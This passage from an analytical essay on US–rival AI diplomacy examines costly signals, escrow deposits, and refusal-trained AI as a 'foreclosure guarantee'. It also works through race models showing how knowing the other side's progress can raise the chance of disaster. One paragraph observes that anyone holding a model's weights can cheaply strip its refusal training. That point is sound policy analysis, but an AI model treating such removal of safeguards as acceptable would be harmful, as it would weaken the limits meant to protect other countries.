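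Even a sincere declaration becomes less reassuring over time because a government's intentions may change, which is known as the type shift problem. Suppose a rival is 90 per cent confident that a government would use its power with restraint, and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a restrained government becomes aggressive and stays so. The rival's confidence falls to 81 per cent after two years, 77 per cent after three and 54 per cent after ten. Patell and Guest suggest that regular diplomacy can help because each new meeting gives some evidence that intentions have not changed. They class private assurances as cheap talk but regard them as noisy evidence that still has some value.

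They then ask which of Quek's four kinds of cost would distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one in these conditions.

| Kind of cost | Their assessment for a state that may gain a decisive advantage |
|---|---|
| Sunk | Poorly suited: an aggressive state gains more by avoiding a preventive attack, so it will pay too |
| Instalment | Poorly suited for the same reason |
| Tying hands | Probably too weak alone: foreign audiences lose their power to punish, and voters may not want to |
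| Reducible | Among the more promising, if the cost can be made large enough |

A reducible cost for restraint might be an escrow, in which the United States would hand over valuable assets and get them back only if it kept its promise. Suppose the gain from breaking the promise is 100 and there is an 80 per cent chance that the holder would keep the assets if the promise were broken. To deter cheating, the deposit would have to be worth more than 125. If powerful AI then made the American economy ten times larger, the government might be willing to lose a deposit that had looked enormous at the time. A state with a decisive advantage might also be able to take the assets back by force.

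Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling impossible and not just expensive. For instance, developers could train AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and whoever holds the weights can cheaply undo much of the training. The rival would also have to be sure that the known systems had these limits and that there were no hidden systems without them. Ruling out hidden systems would require the same verification that the guarantee might seem to replace.

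CSET's 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, takes a more favourable view of costly signals in AI. It discusses smaller misunderstandings, such as those about whether a government or company means what it announces about military AI or safety, where there is less to gain from deception. Its examples include licensing rules for AI models as sunk costs, lasting checks on chip use as instalment costs, and investment in interpretable models as reducible costs.

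Some of these acts would separate sincere states from insincere ones better than others. An aggressive government might invest in interpretable models as readily as a peaceful one, because it also wants to understand its own weapons. Lasting checks on its chips would hurt it more than they would hurt a peaceful government, since they would limit what it could do in secret. The CSET report also discusses how the AI company Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude in 2022, at the risk of losing customers. The decision gave some evidence of how the company weighed caution against revenue, but weaker evidence of whether it would limit what it built, because it kept the model and went on developing it.

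### How much reassurance a doubtful rival needs

The sceptical argument usually concerns a rival that is sure a decisive advantage is possible and that the other side will get it first. Patell and Guest argue that real rivals will be much less certain, and so will need less reassurance to decide against a preventive attack.

Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States trampled it, and would lose 20 by fighting a preventive war that removed the danger. It attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20 per cent. Its estimate of that chance is the product of three probabilities: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would get it first, and that the United States would then use it to trample the rival.

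| Chance that a decisive advantage is possible | Chance that the US gets it first | Highest chance of American aggression that the rival can accept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 67% |
| 30% | 60% | any |

In the first row, the rival holds back only if it is at least 80 per cent confident of American restraint, and cheap talk is very unlikely to persuade a rival that starts out deeply suspicious. In the third row, 33 per cent is enough, and a rival with slightly less confidence might change its mind after a few years of consistent statements and some modest gestures. In the last row, the rival holds back without any reassurance.

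A preventive war that might fail would be less attractive, so a rival could accept still more risk. Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect the American advantage to be temporary. If it thinks it can catch up in three years, American restraint has to last only three years, which also limits the damage from changing intentions.

The calculation also shows that accurate declarations of capability can be dangerous. Suppose the rival puts the chance of American aggression at 40 per cent. With the figures in the second row, the chance of being trampled is 16 per cent and the rival does not attack. If the United States then truthfully reported such rapid progress that the rival became certain America would be first and put the chance of a decisive advantage at 70 per cent, the chance of being trampled would rise to 28 per cent. To keep the rival from attacking, the same announcement would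 also have to reduce its fear of American aggression from 40 to below 29 per cent.

A state also needs less reassurance to refrain from a preventive attack than to stop racing. A rival that is reassured enough not to start a war may still build AI as fast as it can, just in case. The estimates that make Patell and Guest's strategy work would then give it no reason to slow down.

### When knowing the rival's progress adds danger

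*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much caution to take, but caution slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus caution wins. Its AI is safe if it chose full caution, and a disaster for everyone becomes more likely the less caution it took.

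Suppose two teams each consider losing the race as bad as a disaster. Caution runs from 0 to 1, and a winner with caution of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If both teams know that one leads by 0.1, the team behind drops all caution. The leader can then choose a caution of at most 0.1 and still win, so the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. If the lead is 0.8, the leader can choose a caution of 0.8, and the chance is 20 per cent.

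The table gives the average chance of disaster when capabilities vary evenly between teams. In the first column of figures, capability ranges from 0 to 1, as caution can. In the last column its range is twice as wide, so capability matters more than risk-taking.

| What the teams know | Capability from 0 to 1 | Capability from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% |
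| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Information about how close the race is does not make it safer and can make it more dangerous. A team without this information has to choose a level of caution that suits an average race. A team that knows the race is close cuts its caution sharply, and the added danger outweighs the safety gained when a team knows it is far ahead and takes more care.

A real government knows something about its own programme, so a declaration corresponds to the step from the second row to the third. In one column that step changes nothing, and in the other it raises the chance of disaster by 9 percentage points, much less than the step from total ignorance does. The teams in the model also run only one race and cannot negotiate. Two governments that learned they were level might instead try to agree on safety rules, and accurate figures could help them write those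 rules.

The model gives a more hopeful result for declarations of intention. Suppose each team minds losing only half as much as a disaster, perhaps because it trusts the other to share the benefits. When both teams' capabilities are known and range from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster falls from 42 to 23 per cent, if the teams are as cautious as the race allows. A government that publishes its progress may therefore make its rival hurry, whereas one that convinces its rival that losing would be tolerable makes both sides safer. But the most helpful assurance is also the one an aggressive government would most like its rival to believe.

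### What a declaration can change before inspectors arrive

Whether an unverifiable declaration should change what a rival does depends on the decision the rival faces, because a small, reversible step requires much less trust than a large one. The sceptic's conclusion that it never should is therefore too general.

Suppose a government is considering delaying a new model's release by a month to run more safety tests. If it would lose 1 when its rival cheats and gain 1 when the rival also delays, it needs at least 50 per cent confidence that the rival will delay. Now suppose it is considering whether to stop training its most powerful models. If it would lose 20 when the rival cheats and still gain only 1 when the rival also stops, it needs about 95 per cent confidence. A declaration that raises its confidence from 45 to 55 per cent could reasonably persuade it to delay the release but not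 to stop training. For the decision about training, the sceptic's advice to wait for verification is sound.

Governments could also publish figures that inspectors or intelligence agencies might check later. If two states each declared their total number of advanced chips every year, sellers' records might eventually contradict one of them. A state that declared a million chips when its suppliers had sold it 1.15 million would have to account for the other 150,000, some of which might have failed or be in storage. Sealed records of training runs could serve the same purpose without revealing the details immediately. A state that expected inspections within a few years would have some reason to report accurately from the start, as the Soviet defence minister had in 1988.

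These declarations would have to use common definitions, beginning with what counts as an advanced chip. The American and Chinese governments have not yet published even a simpler definition, that of the incidents they will report to each other. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026.
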